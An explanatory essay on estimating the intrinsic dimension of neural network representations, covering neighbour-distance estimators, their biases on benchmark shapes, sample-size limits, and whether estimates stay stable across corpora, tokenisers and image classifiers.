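# Testing whether intrinsic-dimension estimates depend on the dataset, tokeniser or model

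## What intrinsic dimension is and which changes should leave an estimate alone

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a data set locally, which is usually far smaller than the number used to record the data. A wire bent through a room has intrinsic dimension one. Any point on it can be located with three numbers, but the distance from one end of the wire is enough. A crumpled sheet of paper in the same room has intrinsic dimension two, because a small enough patch of it is nearly flat. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, define intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of variables that accurately describes the important features of a system.

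Researchers now estimate the intrinsic dimension of neural networks' internal representations, and the estimates are small. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between about 5 and 38 for language models whose internal vectors have 768 to 4096 coordinates. Nobody knows the true value for a trained network, so nobody can check such an estimate directly. Instead, researchers tend to argue that a result is probably not an accident of the set-up if it recurs with another dataset, tokeniser or architecture. The strength of that argument depends on what they changed and what they were trying to measure.

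### From a data set to a point cloud

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's representation at that layer. If 10,000 photographs are run through an image classifier, their vectors from layer 12 form a cloud of 10,000 points, and their vectors from layer 13 form another. An estimator is a formula that uses a finite sample of points to guess the intrinsic dimension, so applying it to each cloud gives one number per layer. Most papers in this area plot how that number rises and falls with depth.

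Language models require more decisions. The text comes from a corpus, a collection from one source such as Wikipedia articles or novels. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces one vector per token at every layer. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) notes that the cloud is obvious for images, with one point per image, whereas a single prompt yields many vectors. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) keep only the last token's vector, because in their models only that vector has access to the whole sequence. They drew 50,000 sequences from each of three corpora and split them into sets of 10,000. Each sequence was 20 tokens long, counted in the units of the corpus text rather than those of any model's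 tokeniser, so every model received the same text.

A cloud can also consist of all the token vectors of a single prompt, in which case it describes one text. Or it can consist of the rows of the embedding table, which stores one vector for each entry in the tokeniser's vocabulary, and then no corpus is needed. There is no particular reason to expect these clouds to have the same dimension.

The tokeniser is the hardest of these factors to vary alone, because a trained model's weights fit one vocabulary. A clean comparison needs models trained from scratch that differ only in tokeniser, and *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) includes a suite of such models. Even then, tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so models trained on the same number of tokens have seen different amounts of text. *TokSuite* (2025),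 which measures how the choice of tokeniser affects a model's behaviour, holds the token count fixed for its main comparison and adds four models with the amount of text held fixed instead. Most studies of dimension compare ready-made models from different families, where tokeniser, architecture and training data all change together. Estimates that agree have held across all three changes, but when they disagree, the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

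### Estimators built on distances between neighbours

The common estimators use the fact that, in d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the count on a wire, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into a statistical estimate. Take a point x and the distances r₁, r₂, …, rₖ to its k nearest neighbours, and assume that the points are about equally dense throughout that small ball. The k − 1 nearer neighbours then lie scattered evenly through the ball of radius rₖ, and the chance that any one of them lies within r of the centre is (r/rₖ)^d. It follows that the natural logarithm of rₖ/r has an average of 1/d. Averaging the observed logarithms and inverting gives the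 estimate at x:

d̂(x) = (k − 1) / [log(rₖ/r₁) + log(rₖ/r₂) + … + log(rₖ/rₖ₋₁)]

For example, three neighbours at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 2 divided by 0.329, or about 6. Levina and Bickel average the result over all points and over k from 10 to 20. Many later users average the inverses instead, a correction due to MacKay and Ghahramani. Levina and Bickel tried their method on 698 pictures of an artificial face, each 64 by 64 pixels, in which only the lighting and two angles of the head varied. They thought the resulting estimate of 4.3 was reasonable, since describing flat pictures of a turning head takes a little more than the three numbers that generated them.

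TwoNN, the estimator that Facco and colleagues introduced, is the case k = 2. Using only two neighbours keeps the ball as small as possible, so the assumption of even density has to hold over the smallest possible region. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows a Pareto law: the chance that μ exceeds a value t is t^(−d), whatever the local density. With one ratio from each of N points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

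d̂ = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

A mean log ratio of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10, and a mean of 0.05 gives 20. An unbiased version has N − 1 in the numerator, which makes little difference for large samples. Facco and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, after leaving out the largest tenth. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, they estimated a dimension of 2.01.

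The ratios get closer to 1 as the dimension grows. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives the average ratio as d/(d − 1), which is 1.11 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in a hundred. The estimator therefore has to rely on smaller and smaller differences from 1, and its estimates tend to be too low on high-dimensional data.

Noise is a separate trouble. A slightly fuzzy wire looks three-dimensional from close enough, and the two nearest neighbours are as close as one can get. GRIDE, from Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, allows for this by using neighbours farther out. In its usual form it takes the ratio of the distance to the 2k-th neighbour to the distance to the k-th, μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ, which has the density

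f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B is the beta function, a standard normalising constant. No closed formula gives the estimate, so a computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. Setting k = 1 returns TwoNN.

The same paper shows how much the choice of k can matter, using 5,000 noisy points along a spiral in three dimensions. Only one variable is free, so the true dimension is 1.

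| Neighbours used | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

We know the last row is right in this example because we know how the data were made. With real data, we may not know this. Levina and Bickel remark that a noisy line can count as one-dimensional or two-dimensional depending on the scale, and they suggest reporting different estimates for different scales. Researchers usually vary k and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate barely changes. Cheng and colleagues choose theirs by eye. The choice of k partly determines what is being measured, so two studies that use very different neighbourhood sizes may disagree without either being wrong.

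### The argument for stability

An estimate that is supposed to describe X should stay the same when something irrelevant to X changes, and it should move when X changes. People often forget the second requirement, but stability alone doesn't show that an estimate describes X, because a formula that returned 12 for every input would pass any stability test.

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) gives a good example of an irrelevant feature changing an estimate. Earlier work had found that the dimension of the embedding table grows with model size in Pythia, a family of open language models, with the Levina–Bickel estimate rising from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Quemy reproduced those figures, then removed the tenth of the rows with the shortest vectors and got between 10 and 17 at every size. The short rows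 sit near the origin, at almost the same distance from any long row. They become that row's nearest neighbours, which brings the distance ratios close to 1 and makes the formula return a large dimension. Putting back only the padding rows, which training never touched, restored the inflation. Padding is an implementation detail of the tokeniser, and a claim about how a model arranges its vocabulary should not depend on it. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it includes a sensible control, in which removing a random tenth of the rows slightly raised the estimates.

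Padding is an easy case. A new corpus is harder, because whether it is irrelevant depends on the claim.

Which changes should leave an intrinsic-dimension estimate alone depends on what the estimate is meant to describe. If the claim is that ordinary written English has a dimension of about ten, it is about language in general, so the estimate should stay about the same when the corpus, model or tokeniser changes. If the claim is that one particular model spreads its representations out in its middle layers, the result should still hold on another corpus of ordinary text, but it may differ for another model, and the tokeniser counts as part of what is being described. If the claim is about one text, for example that a machine wrote a given essay, the estimate has to differ between texts to be useful, but the conclusion should stay the same when a different model is used to compute it, because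 the model is only an instrument.

Much of this arguably asks for too much. A network produces a layer's point cloud from a particular data set, so the cloud's dimension depends on both the data and the model. If estimates differ between two corpora, the difference may reflect the corpora rather than a fault in the estimator. Several results fit this view. Schulte and Rügamer cite work in which the estimated dimension varies between classes of image within one data set. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that models learn lower-dimensional data sets more easily, which would be hard to discover if every data set had to give the same estimate.

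Sampling error is also unlikely to explain a large gap between estimates. Under TwoNN's assumptions, the standard error is roughly the dimension divided by the square root of the number of points. An estimate of 20 from 10,000 points therefore has a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of 5 between the estimates for two corpora needs some other cause.

The joint view seems to describe correctly what the estimators measure. But if agreement between corpora confirms a result and disagreement is treated as a discovery about the corpora, no outcome can count against the method. Researchers can avoid this by naming the suspected cause of a difference, equalising it, and measuring again.

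In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions. They gave the model Qwen3-8B 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition, and applied GRIDE to the last-token vectors. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. This may have reflected the number of different words rather than nouns' richer meanings, since the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When they cut both classes to 25 words, each occurring 400 times, prepositions had the higher dimension.

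Osman and colleagues attribute this to how often each word occurs in the sample. Vectors for the same word in different contexts cluster together. If a word occurs more often than the neighbourhood size, all of a point's neighbours can be the same word, and the estimate measures how that word varies with context. If it occurs less often, the neighbourhood includes other words, and the estimate begins to measure variation across the vocabulary. The switch begins when the number of distinct words equals the number of samples divided by the neighbourhood size. Osman and colleagues count the neighbourhood up to the farther of GRIDE's two neighbours, so in the comparison above the threshold is 10,000 divided by 128, or about 78 words. There were fewer distinct prepositions than this and far more distinct nouns. The first comparison was therefore roughly between the variation of single prepositions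 and the spread of nouns as a class.

Both sides can cite this result. A difference between data sets that looked linguistic depended heavily on how varied the samples were. But the dependence follows a regular pattern, and the paper treats it as a discovery about how language models organise words. The result is also a reason to expect tokenisers to matter for last-token clouds, since a tokeniser that cuts words into smaller pieces may leave fewer distinct final tokens in the sample.

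The second premise needs a separate test, using an alteration that should change the estimate. For claims about language, the standard test is a shuffled control, which repeats the measurement on text in random order. Cheng and colleagues shuffle the tokens of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, which keeps the frequency of every word but destroys grammar and meaning. If an estimate stayed the same after shuffling, it could still be stable across corpora, but it would be hard to argue that it reflected the processing of language.

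### Agreement in level, in profile and in ordering

"Agreement" can mean different things in different papers. Two sources agree in level if they give nearly the same estimate. They agree in profile if their estimates rise and fall at the same layers, even if the values differ. They agree in ordering if they rank the same texts, images or models in the same order.

The figures below are invented. They show three models, each measured at an early, a middle and a late layer on two corpora.

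| Model | Corpus A: early, middle, late | Corpus B: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 18, 11 | 20, 44, 24 |
| Q | 10, 21, 12 | 19, 40, 22 |
| R | 11, 24, 13 | 18, 36, 20 |

On both corpora, every model's estimated dimension rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls. The estimates for corpus B are between one and a half and two and a half times as large as those for corpus A. The ordering of the models is also completely different, with model R having the highest dimension at every layer on corpus A and the lowest on corpus B.

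This table supports the claim that models expand their representations in the middle layers, but not the claim that better models have lower dimension, because the ranking depends on the corpus. Close agreement between two models' estimates can also mislead. If ten texts all have dimensions between 9 and 10, two models may match closely on every text and still rank the texts quite differently.

A fixed threshold is the most demanding use of an estimate, because it works only if the level of the estimates carries over from one setting to another. Someone who looked only at the middle layers on corpus A might treat any estimate above 25 as abnormal, but that rule would flag all three models on corpus B.

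## Tests on data whose dimension is known

Two corpora may give the same estimate because they have the same dimension, or because the estimator returns roughly that number for any point cloud of that size. Running the estimator on points drawn from a sphere, a cube or a curved surface can distinguish these explanations because the correct dimension is known, whereas adding more corpora can't. It makes sense to run this check before comparing corpora.

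Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that one can always draw a single curve through every point of any finite data set, so the points alone don't determine a dimension. Strictly speaking, only the source of the points has a dimension, and an estimator has to infer it from a sample.

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, describe a theorem by Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman about shapes of bounded curvature. It shows that the best possible estimator's probability of giving the wrong whole-number dimension shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, even on the shape that is hardest for it. The rate depends on how tightly the shapes may bend, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any estimator in common use comes close to the best one.

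### Results on benchmark shapes

Binnie and colleagues ran 13 estimators on 24 standard shapes with dimensions from 1 to 70. They drew 20 samples of each size (625, 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 points) from each shape and tried a range of settings, such as the neighbourhood size k. The table shows some of their average estimates for 5,000 points, using the setting that came closest to the true dimension. This makes the estimators look more accurate than they would be in practice, where the true dimension is unknown and can't guide the choice of setting. The last column is the correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the share of point pairs within a given distance grows as that distance increases.

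| Shape | True dimension | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood (Levina–Bickel) | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cube | 10 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Cube | 17 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| Cube | 24 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 17.7 |
| Cube | 70 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 36.0 |

Most of the 13 estimators did well up to about six dimensions but poorly beyond that. Schulte and Rügamer plot TwoNN and maximum-likelihood estimates against the true dimension, and find that underestimation grows drastically as the true dimension rises. They think this matters more now because representations have become longer. The vectors of the image model DINO, for example, grew to 4,096 coordinates in its third version. Published estimates for language models reach well into the range where the errors are large. Nobody knows whether those models' representations behave like cubes, but if they did,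 a TwoNN estimate of 38 from 5,000 points would correspond to a true dimension of around 60.

Larger samples reduce the error only slightly. On the 70-dimensional cube, TwoNN's average estimate was 38.1 with 625 points, 39.2 with 1,250, 39.9 with 2,500 and 41.7 with 5,000. A researcher who doubled the sample from 1,250 to 2,500 points might well conclude that the estimate had settled, though it was still about 30 too low.

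The estimators underestimate the dimension of some benchmark shapes by a larger proportion than others, so they can rank shapes in the wrong order. With 5,000 points, GRIDE's best estimate is 6.6 for a ten-dimensional shape with uneven density and 7.4 for a nine-dimensional paraboloid. The correlation dimension does worse, with 3.9 for the same ten-dimensional shape and 5.8 for a six-dimensional curved shape. Schulte and Rügamer accept that comparisons between data sets would still be sound if every estimate were too low by the same proportion, but argue that the bias isn't consistent across the layers of a network.

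Some estimators avoid the shortfall on cubes. DANCo measures the distances and angles between neighbours, then finds the dimension at which points on a sphere give the most similar measurements. Its estimate for the 70-dimensional cube is within about one of the true dimension. But this calibration relies on the data resembling those spheres. On a curved 12-dimensional shape, DANCo's estimate was about 17 at the settings that worked best across the whole collection. Binnie and colleagues found no estimator that performed satisfactorily on curved data above six dimensions, and they recommend using several estimators and settings.

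### Why the estimates are usually too low

Points near the edge of a shape have neighbours on only one side, which breaks the assumption that neighbours fill a ball evenly. In high dimensions, most points are near an edge. About 4% of a square's area lies within one hundredth of its width from a side, compared with 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%, of the volume of a 70-dimensional cube.

Underestimation is so common that papers in this area usually describe their estimates as lower bounds, as Schulte and Rügamer report, but estimates can also be too high. Binnie and colleagues also sampled 2,500 points from the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, which has six dimensions and no edge, recording each point as 16 numbers. They compared these with 2,500 points from a six-dimensional sphere. As k grew, the estimators based on neighbour distances settled on values that were too high for the rotations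 and too low for the sphere.

The bias is hard to correct because it depends on the shape of the data. Scaling estimates up by the shortfall measured on cubes would make the correlation dimension too high on sets of rotations, where it is already accurate. Choosing the right correction for a network's representations would require knowing a good deal about their shape.

### The limit set by the number of pairs

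Another problem with the correlation dimension is that a finite sample can support estimates only up to a certain size. This follows from simple counting, and Eckmann and Ruelle published the limit in 1992.

N points form about N²/2 pairs. Suppose the cloud has size D, and the share of pairs closer than r grows as (r/D)^d. A researcher plots this share against r on logarithmic axes and reads d from the slope. Let the smallest distance on the plot be ρ times the size of the cloud. The expected number of pairs closer than that is

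½ N² ρ^d

If this number is below one, there is usually nothing to plot at that distance. Requiring at least one pair and taking logarithms gives

d ≤ (2 log N − log 2) / log(1/ρ)

The log 2 makes little difference for large samples, so the usual form of the limit is 2 log N / log(1/ρ).

With 10,000 points and distances that span a factor of ten, the limit on the estimated dimension is 2 × 4 / 1 = 8. Each further dimension requires about 3.2 times as many points, so estimating a dimension of 20 over the same range would require ten billion points.

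Suppose someone measures a collection of novels whose representations have a true dimension of 15 and a collection of computer programs whose representations have a true dimension of 40. If both samples contain 10,000 points and both plots cover a factor of ten in distance, neither estimate can exceed 8, and both may come out a little below it. The estimates would then agree because the samples are the same size, and a third or fourth collection of that size would probably give a similar estimate.

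Binnie and colleagues object that the derivation assumes the same rate of growth up to the size of the cloud, which is generally false. Their own results illustrate this. A 70-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has a longest diagonal of about 8.4, but two random points in it are typically about 3.4 apart and rarely more than 4.5. The share of pairs within distance r therefore reaches nearly 100% long before r reaches the size of the cloud. To get there, it has to climb more steeply at short distances, so a slope measured at those distances can exceed the limit.

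I think this weakens the limit without removing it. The counting argument still works if D is the distance at which the steady growth stops, rather than the full size of the cloud. Then 5,000 points can support an estimate of 36 only if the distances on the plot span a factor of 1.6 or less, which is a very short range for judging whether a line is straight.

Other estimators have upper limits for different reasons. WODCap, for example, draws a ball around each of two neighbouring points and counts the sample points in the overlap. The overlap takes up a smaller share of the ball in higher dimensions. With k neighbours, the smallest share the method can measure is 2/(k + 1), so its estimate can't exceed the dimension corresponding to that share, even if the data's true dimension is higher.

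In the benchmark, WODCap at a single fixed setting gave an estimate of 13.12 for eight shapes whose true dimensions were 12, 17, 18, 20, 20, 24, 24 and 70. The estimates did not visibly vary between samples and had probably hit a ceiling. If the shapes had been eight corpora, the agreement would have looked very strong.

### Noise, curvature and the search for a plateau

Noise can raise a dimension estimate more when the surrounding space has many more dimensions than the underlying shape. Binnie and colleagues placed a ten-dimensional sphere and a six-dimensional sphere in 11-dimensional space. Some estimators that handled noise well on the ten-dimensional sphere greatly overestimated the dimension of the six-dimensional one. Noise can add only one dimension to the ten-dimensional sphere, so a good result on it is weak evidence that an estimator is robust to noise.

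Of the estimators they tested, the correlation dimension resisted this kind of noise best. That is a relative judgement. In *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024), Jones tested the correlation dimension on six standard shapes of at most three dimensions and counted how often it gave the right answer:

| Noise | Smaller samples | Larger samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.3% |
| Half the maximum | 75.8% | 32.5% |
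| Maximum | 16.7% | 0% |

The larger samples did worse at every noise level. The fall under noise was likely steeper because neighbours get closer together as a sample grows, until the distances between them are mostly noise. Collecting more data while keeping k fixed can therefore make an estimate worse.

Larger neighbourhoods reduce this problem but increase the error from curvature. Many estimators treat the shape around each point as flat, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux explain that this approximation gets worse farther from the point. A shape can also bend in many more ways in a high-dimensional space. By their count, describing how a d-dimensional shape bends at one point in a space of p coordinates takes d(p − d) separate curvatures. That is two for a Swiss roll, but 40,860 for a ten-dimensional shape among the 4,096 coordinates of a language model's vectors. An estimator's success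 on a Swiss roll is therefore modest evidence that it will work on a language model's vectors.

Curvature can also bias different estimators in different directions. Local principal component analysis (local PCA) fits a flat surface to each point's neighbours and counts the directions in which they spread. When the neighbourhood is large enough to include a bend, the neighbours stick out of the flat surface and local PCA may count an extra direction. Binnie and colleagues found this on 10,000 points from the surface of a ring doughnut. With larger neighbourhoods, local PCA reported three dimensions instead of two, starting around the inner side of the ring. The maximum-likelihood estimate made fewer such errors as the neighbourhoods grew. On bowl-shaped and saddle-shaped surfaces it drifted slightly downwards instead, perhaps because a straight line between two points on a bent surface is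 shorter than the path along the surface.

Researchers who vary k in search of a plateau hope to find an intermediate scale, large enough that noise has little effect and small enough that the shape is nearly flat.

GRIDE changes the scale by using more distant neighbours. Discarding points at random does the same for TwoNN, because each remaining point's two nearest neighbours are then farther away. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) compares the two methods on a flat two-dimensional cloud with noise in a third direction. Once the neighbourhoods were larger than the noise, GRIDE approached the true value of 2 faster and fluctuated less. This is expected, since discarding points also discards information.

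A plateau suggests that the estimate doesn't depend on the exact choice of k, but the value can still be wrong. The estimates for the six-dimensional sphere and the rotations both levelled off as k grew, and both were wrong. With 5,000 points from the 70-dimensional cube, two settings of the maximum-likelihood estimator gave 39.9 and 43.2, which are much closer to each other than to 70.

There may also be no plateau if the shape begins to bend at distances no larger than the noise. Often k is only one of several settings; local PCA, for example, also needs a rule for how much spread a direction must have to count towards the dimension. On one curved six-dimensional shape, eight such rules gave estimates from 5.3 to 11.1 with the same points and the same k. If one of these rules gave similar estimates for different corpora, that would not be evidence that the rule was a good one.

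### The participation ratio and its sample-size bias

Some researchers use a linear measure of dimension instead. The participation ratio starts from the variances of a cloud along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated. If these variances are λ₁, λ₂, and so on, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten equal variances give a participation ratio of 10. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance. The participation ratio measures how the whole cloud of points spreads across directions, so it can differ a great deal from the intrinsic dimension. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2.

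The usual calculation is biased when there are few inputs or few recorded neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with P inputs, Q neurons and a true participation ratio γ, the calculated value approximately satisfies

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

This assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that the inputs all produce vectors of about the same length, and likewise for the neurons. To see where the extra terms come from, suppose each input's vector has length 1. The true participation ratio is then 1 divided by the average squared similarity between two separate inputs, where similarity is the inner product of their vectors. The usual calculation averages over all P² pairings, including the P pairings of an input with itself, which have a similarity of 1 and so add about 1/P to the average. Pairing each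 neuron with itself adds about 1/Q in the same way.

Using too few inputs can make corpora with very different dimensions look similar. If two corpora have true participation ratios of 200 and 1,000, and each is measured with 100 inputs to a model that has 4,096 neurons in a layer, the formula predicts estimates of about 66 and 89. The second true value is five times the first, but its estimate is only about a third larger, because the 1/P term is the same for both corpora and larger than the contribution of either true value. With fewer inputs, the estimates would be even closer.

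Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving out the self-pairings and averaging only over terms in which all the inputs differ and all the neurons differ. This gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator. The ratio of the two still has a small bias, which they consider negligible in general. They also provide a version that corrects only for the inputs, for use when every neuron can be recorded, as is usually possible with a language model.

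The corrected measure recovered the true value on synthetic data. Chun and colleagues then applied it to brain recordings and to the activations of a large language model, and report that it did not depend on sample size. The synthetic test is more informative because the true value is known only for the synthetic data. They also describe TwoNN as invariant to sample size. This is nearly right on the 70-dimensional cube, but its estimates there were about 40% too low at every sample size. For the language model, the evidence for the corrected measure is its derivation, its results on synthetic data and its stability.

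### Generated images with a known upper bound

Spheres and cubes look nothing like photographs, and Binnie and colleagues warn that many estimators may work less well on data unlike the shapes used to test them. In 2021, Pope and colleagues made more realistic test data with image generators, which are networks that turn a list of numbers into a picture. They limited how many of the numbers could vary. If only ten vary, the pictures can have at most ten dimensions, however many pixels they contain, because a smooth network can't add dimensions to its input. An estimate well above ten must be wrong.

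This fills a gap, but the test can expose only overestimates, such as those caused by noise. A generator may ignore some of its inputs, or several inputs may have the same effect on the picture, so the number of inputs that vary is only an upper bound on the dimension. If 100 inputs vary and an estimator returns 40, the true dimension might be 40 or 100. The test therefore can't expose the underestimates that dominate the benchmarks in high dimensions.

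Schulte and Rügamer cite the 2021 work for its measurements of common image data sets. In their own test of the estimators, they compare the estimates with the exact dimension, which is necessary for detecting underestimates.

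## Image classifiers: the same images through different networks

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "koala" or "butterfly". Classifiers allow a cleaner comparison than language models do because they have no tokeniser. A researcher can run the same pictures through a second network, so any large change in the estimates must come from the network.

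### A rise and fall across 14 networks

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) made what they describe as the first systematic study of how dimension varies through the layers of large image classifiers. They used 14 networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. These were AlexNet (an early and fairly shallow network), eight versions of VGG, and five versions of ResNet (a much deeper design).

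They drew 500 images from each of seven large categories and used the same images for every network. At each chosen layer they ran TwoNN on one category at a time, using a random 450 of its 500 images and repeating this five times. They then averaged the results over the seven categories.

In nearly every network, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell to its lowest value at the output, often around ten. Plotted against relative depth (a layer's position as a fraction of the whole network), the VGG and ResNet curves nearly coincided as they rose. They peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through. AlexNet's estimate rose less.

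The peak values are less reliable than the shape. Ansuini and colleagues treat any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound. TwoNN's estimates for the 70-dimensional cube were far too low even with more than 450 points, so the true dimension at the peak may be well above 120.

Ansuini and colleagues checked how sample size affects the estimates, using a VGG network they had retrained on 1,440 computer-generated pictures of 40 objects, each shown in 36 views. They split the pictures into smaller and smaller sets, down to fewer than 100 pictures, and found stable estimates over a wide range of sizes. One layer with about 100,000 coordinates had an estimated dimension of 19. The stability makes noise at one particular scale a less likely explanation, but stable estimates can still be too low, as they were for the cube.

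The level of the estimates differed between networks at the last hidden layer, just before the output. With 2,000 images drawn from all ImageNet categories, the estimates ranged from about 12 for the deepest ResNet to about 25 for AlexNet. The standard error should be well under 1, so sampling doesn't explain the gap. Ansuini and colleagues relate lower dimension in this layer to better accuracy, which they couldn't do if the estimate were the same in every network.

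### Which parts of the profile depend on training and which on the images

Fourteen networks with similar profiles might share them for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Ansuini and colleagues tested this by changing the training and the pictures separately:

| Network and data | Estimated dimension from input to output |
|---|---|
| Trained VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | Rises, then falls |
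| VGG-16 with random weights, same photographs | Nearly flat |
| Small network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | Falls, with no early rise |
| Same small network, digits with random brightness added | Rises, then falls |
| Same small network, digits with shuffled labels | Rises in the second half, nearly to the maximum possible at the output |

Random weights roughly preserve the distances between pictures, so each layer of the untrained network passes on the low dimension of the input and the profile stays flat. Training raised the estimates in the middle layers and lowered them in the final layers. With shuffled labels, the small network still learned the assigned label of every training picture, but it could do so only by memorising them. The fall in the final layers therefore seems to depend on the labels following a general pattern that the network can learn.

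A linear measure did much worse on the same test. Ansuini and colleagues counted the perpendicular directions needed to cover 90% of the variance in a cloud. The count was about 200 in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, where TwoNN gave an estimate of about 18. It rose and fell in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, so it would have looked very stable across networks while being largely insensitive to what they had learned.

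Ansuini and colleagues also made an artificial cloud of points with the same variances and correlations as the VGG-16 representations but no other structure. TwoNN's estimate for that cloud was much higher and kept growing with sample size. The low estimate for the real representations must depend on something the correlations don't capture, which they take to be curvature.

The digits experiment suggests a possible explanation for the early rise. Adding a random amount of brightness to each picture, the same for all its pixels, stretches the data set in one direction. This cut the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the general effect: if one coordinate of a shape is multiplied by a large factor, the points in a finite sample differ almost entirely along that coordinate, and the measured dimension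 falls to one. A network that undoes the stretching will appear to add dimensions. On that paper's synthetic data, however, the estimates only fell with depth.

So the early rise depends on the images as well as the network. All 14 networks received photographs, which vary widely in overall brightness and contrast, and this alone could make their early layers similar. *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) compares natural photographs with medical images in six VGG and ResNet networks. The depth at which the peak occurred shifted with the kind of image, and its height closely followed the estimated dimension of the raw images. Schulte and Rügamer find an early rise in ResNet-34 even when they measure each ImageNet class separately, but argue that the true dimension cannot rise in this way.

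### Classes that keep their dimension from one network to another

Scheidt and Hansen (2023), in *Universality of Intrinsic Dimension of Latent Representations Across Models*, compared three image transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and process the patches together. They used pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They report that the estimated dimension differed between classes but was shared by the networks, and that this held across pretraining strategies, fine-tuning and model sizes.

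Estimates that change with the class but stay the same across networks are stronger evidence than a constant estimate, which might come from the estimator alone. A ceiling on the estimates can't produce this pattern, because it would flatten the differences between classes too.

Chance is also a poor explanation for close agreement. Ten classes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so two networks would rarely produce the same ranking by chance. With 100 classes, even a rank correlation of 0.3 would be about three standard errors from zero.

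Scheidt and Hansen call the dimensions "universal" in their abstract, without distinguishing whether networks agree on the values or only on how the classes rank. The same ranking across networks would be enough to support the claim that some classes are more complex than others. Matching values would be rather surprising, because Ansuini and colleagues found a twofold range across networks in the last hidden layer, although their networks also differed more in design than Scheidt and Hansen's.

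### How pooling hides differences between classes

Many studies pool all the classes and report a single estimate. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that this misdescribes image collections. A handwritten 2 can change gradually into any other 2 while remaining a 2, but a picture halfway between a 2 and an 8 is probably neither. They therefore expect different classes to lie on separate surfaces, which may have different dimensions.

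Brown and colleagues' evidence for separation comes from image generators. The usual kind of generator is smooth, so it can't produce two separate groups of pictures without also producing something in between. They compared one generator for a whole collection with a separate generator for each class, using the same total computation for each approach. On MNIST, the separate generators improved a standard error score from 19.1 to 13.5. Separate generators for randomly chosen groups worsened it to 23.7, so the improvement didn't come from having more generators. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the results worse, which they attribute to too few pictures in each class.

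Brown and colleagues then applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to the pixels of each class in six collections. Estimates differed widely between classes in every collection except SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, perhaps because their lighting and background vary in similar ways whatever the digit. The results were mostly consistent across neighbourhood sizes, and the team repeated the estimates on random subsets to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

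Brown and colleagues used generated pictures of golden retrievers to test how pooling classes affects the estimate. They made 64,000 pictures with all 120 of the generator's inputs free to vary, and another 64,000 with only one free. The estimates were 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for the two together. The estimate of 3 must be too high, since only one input varied.

That is roughly what the formula predicts. This version of the estimator averages the inverses of the estimates at individual points, so if every picture's nearest neighbours come from its own set, the pooled estimate d satisfies

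1/d = ½ (1/22 + 1/3)

which gives about 5.3. The lower-dimensional class dominates. Two classes with dimensions of 7 and 17.5 would give a pooled estimate of 10, exactly the same as two classes that both have a dimension of 10. TwoNN's maximum-likelihood formula behaves in the same way.

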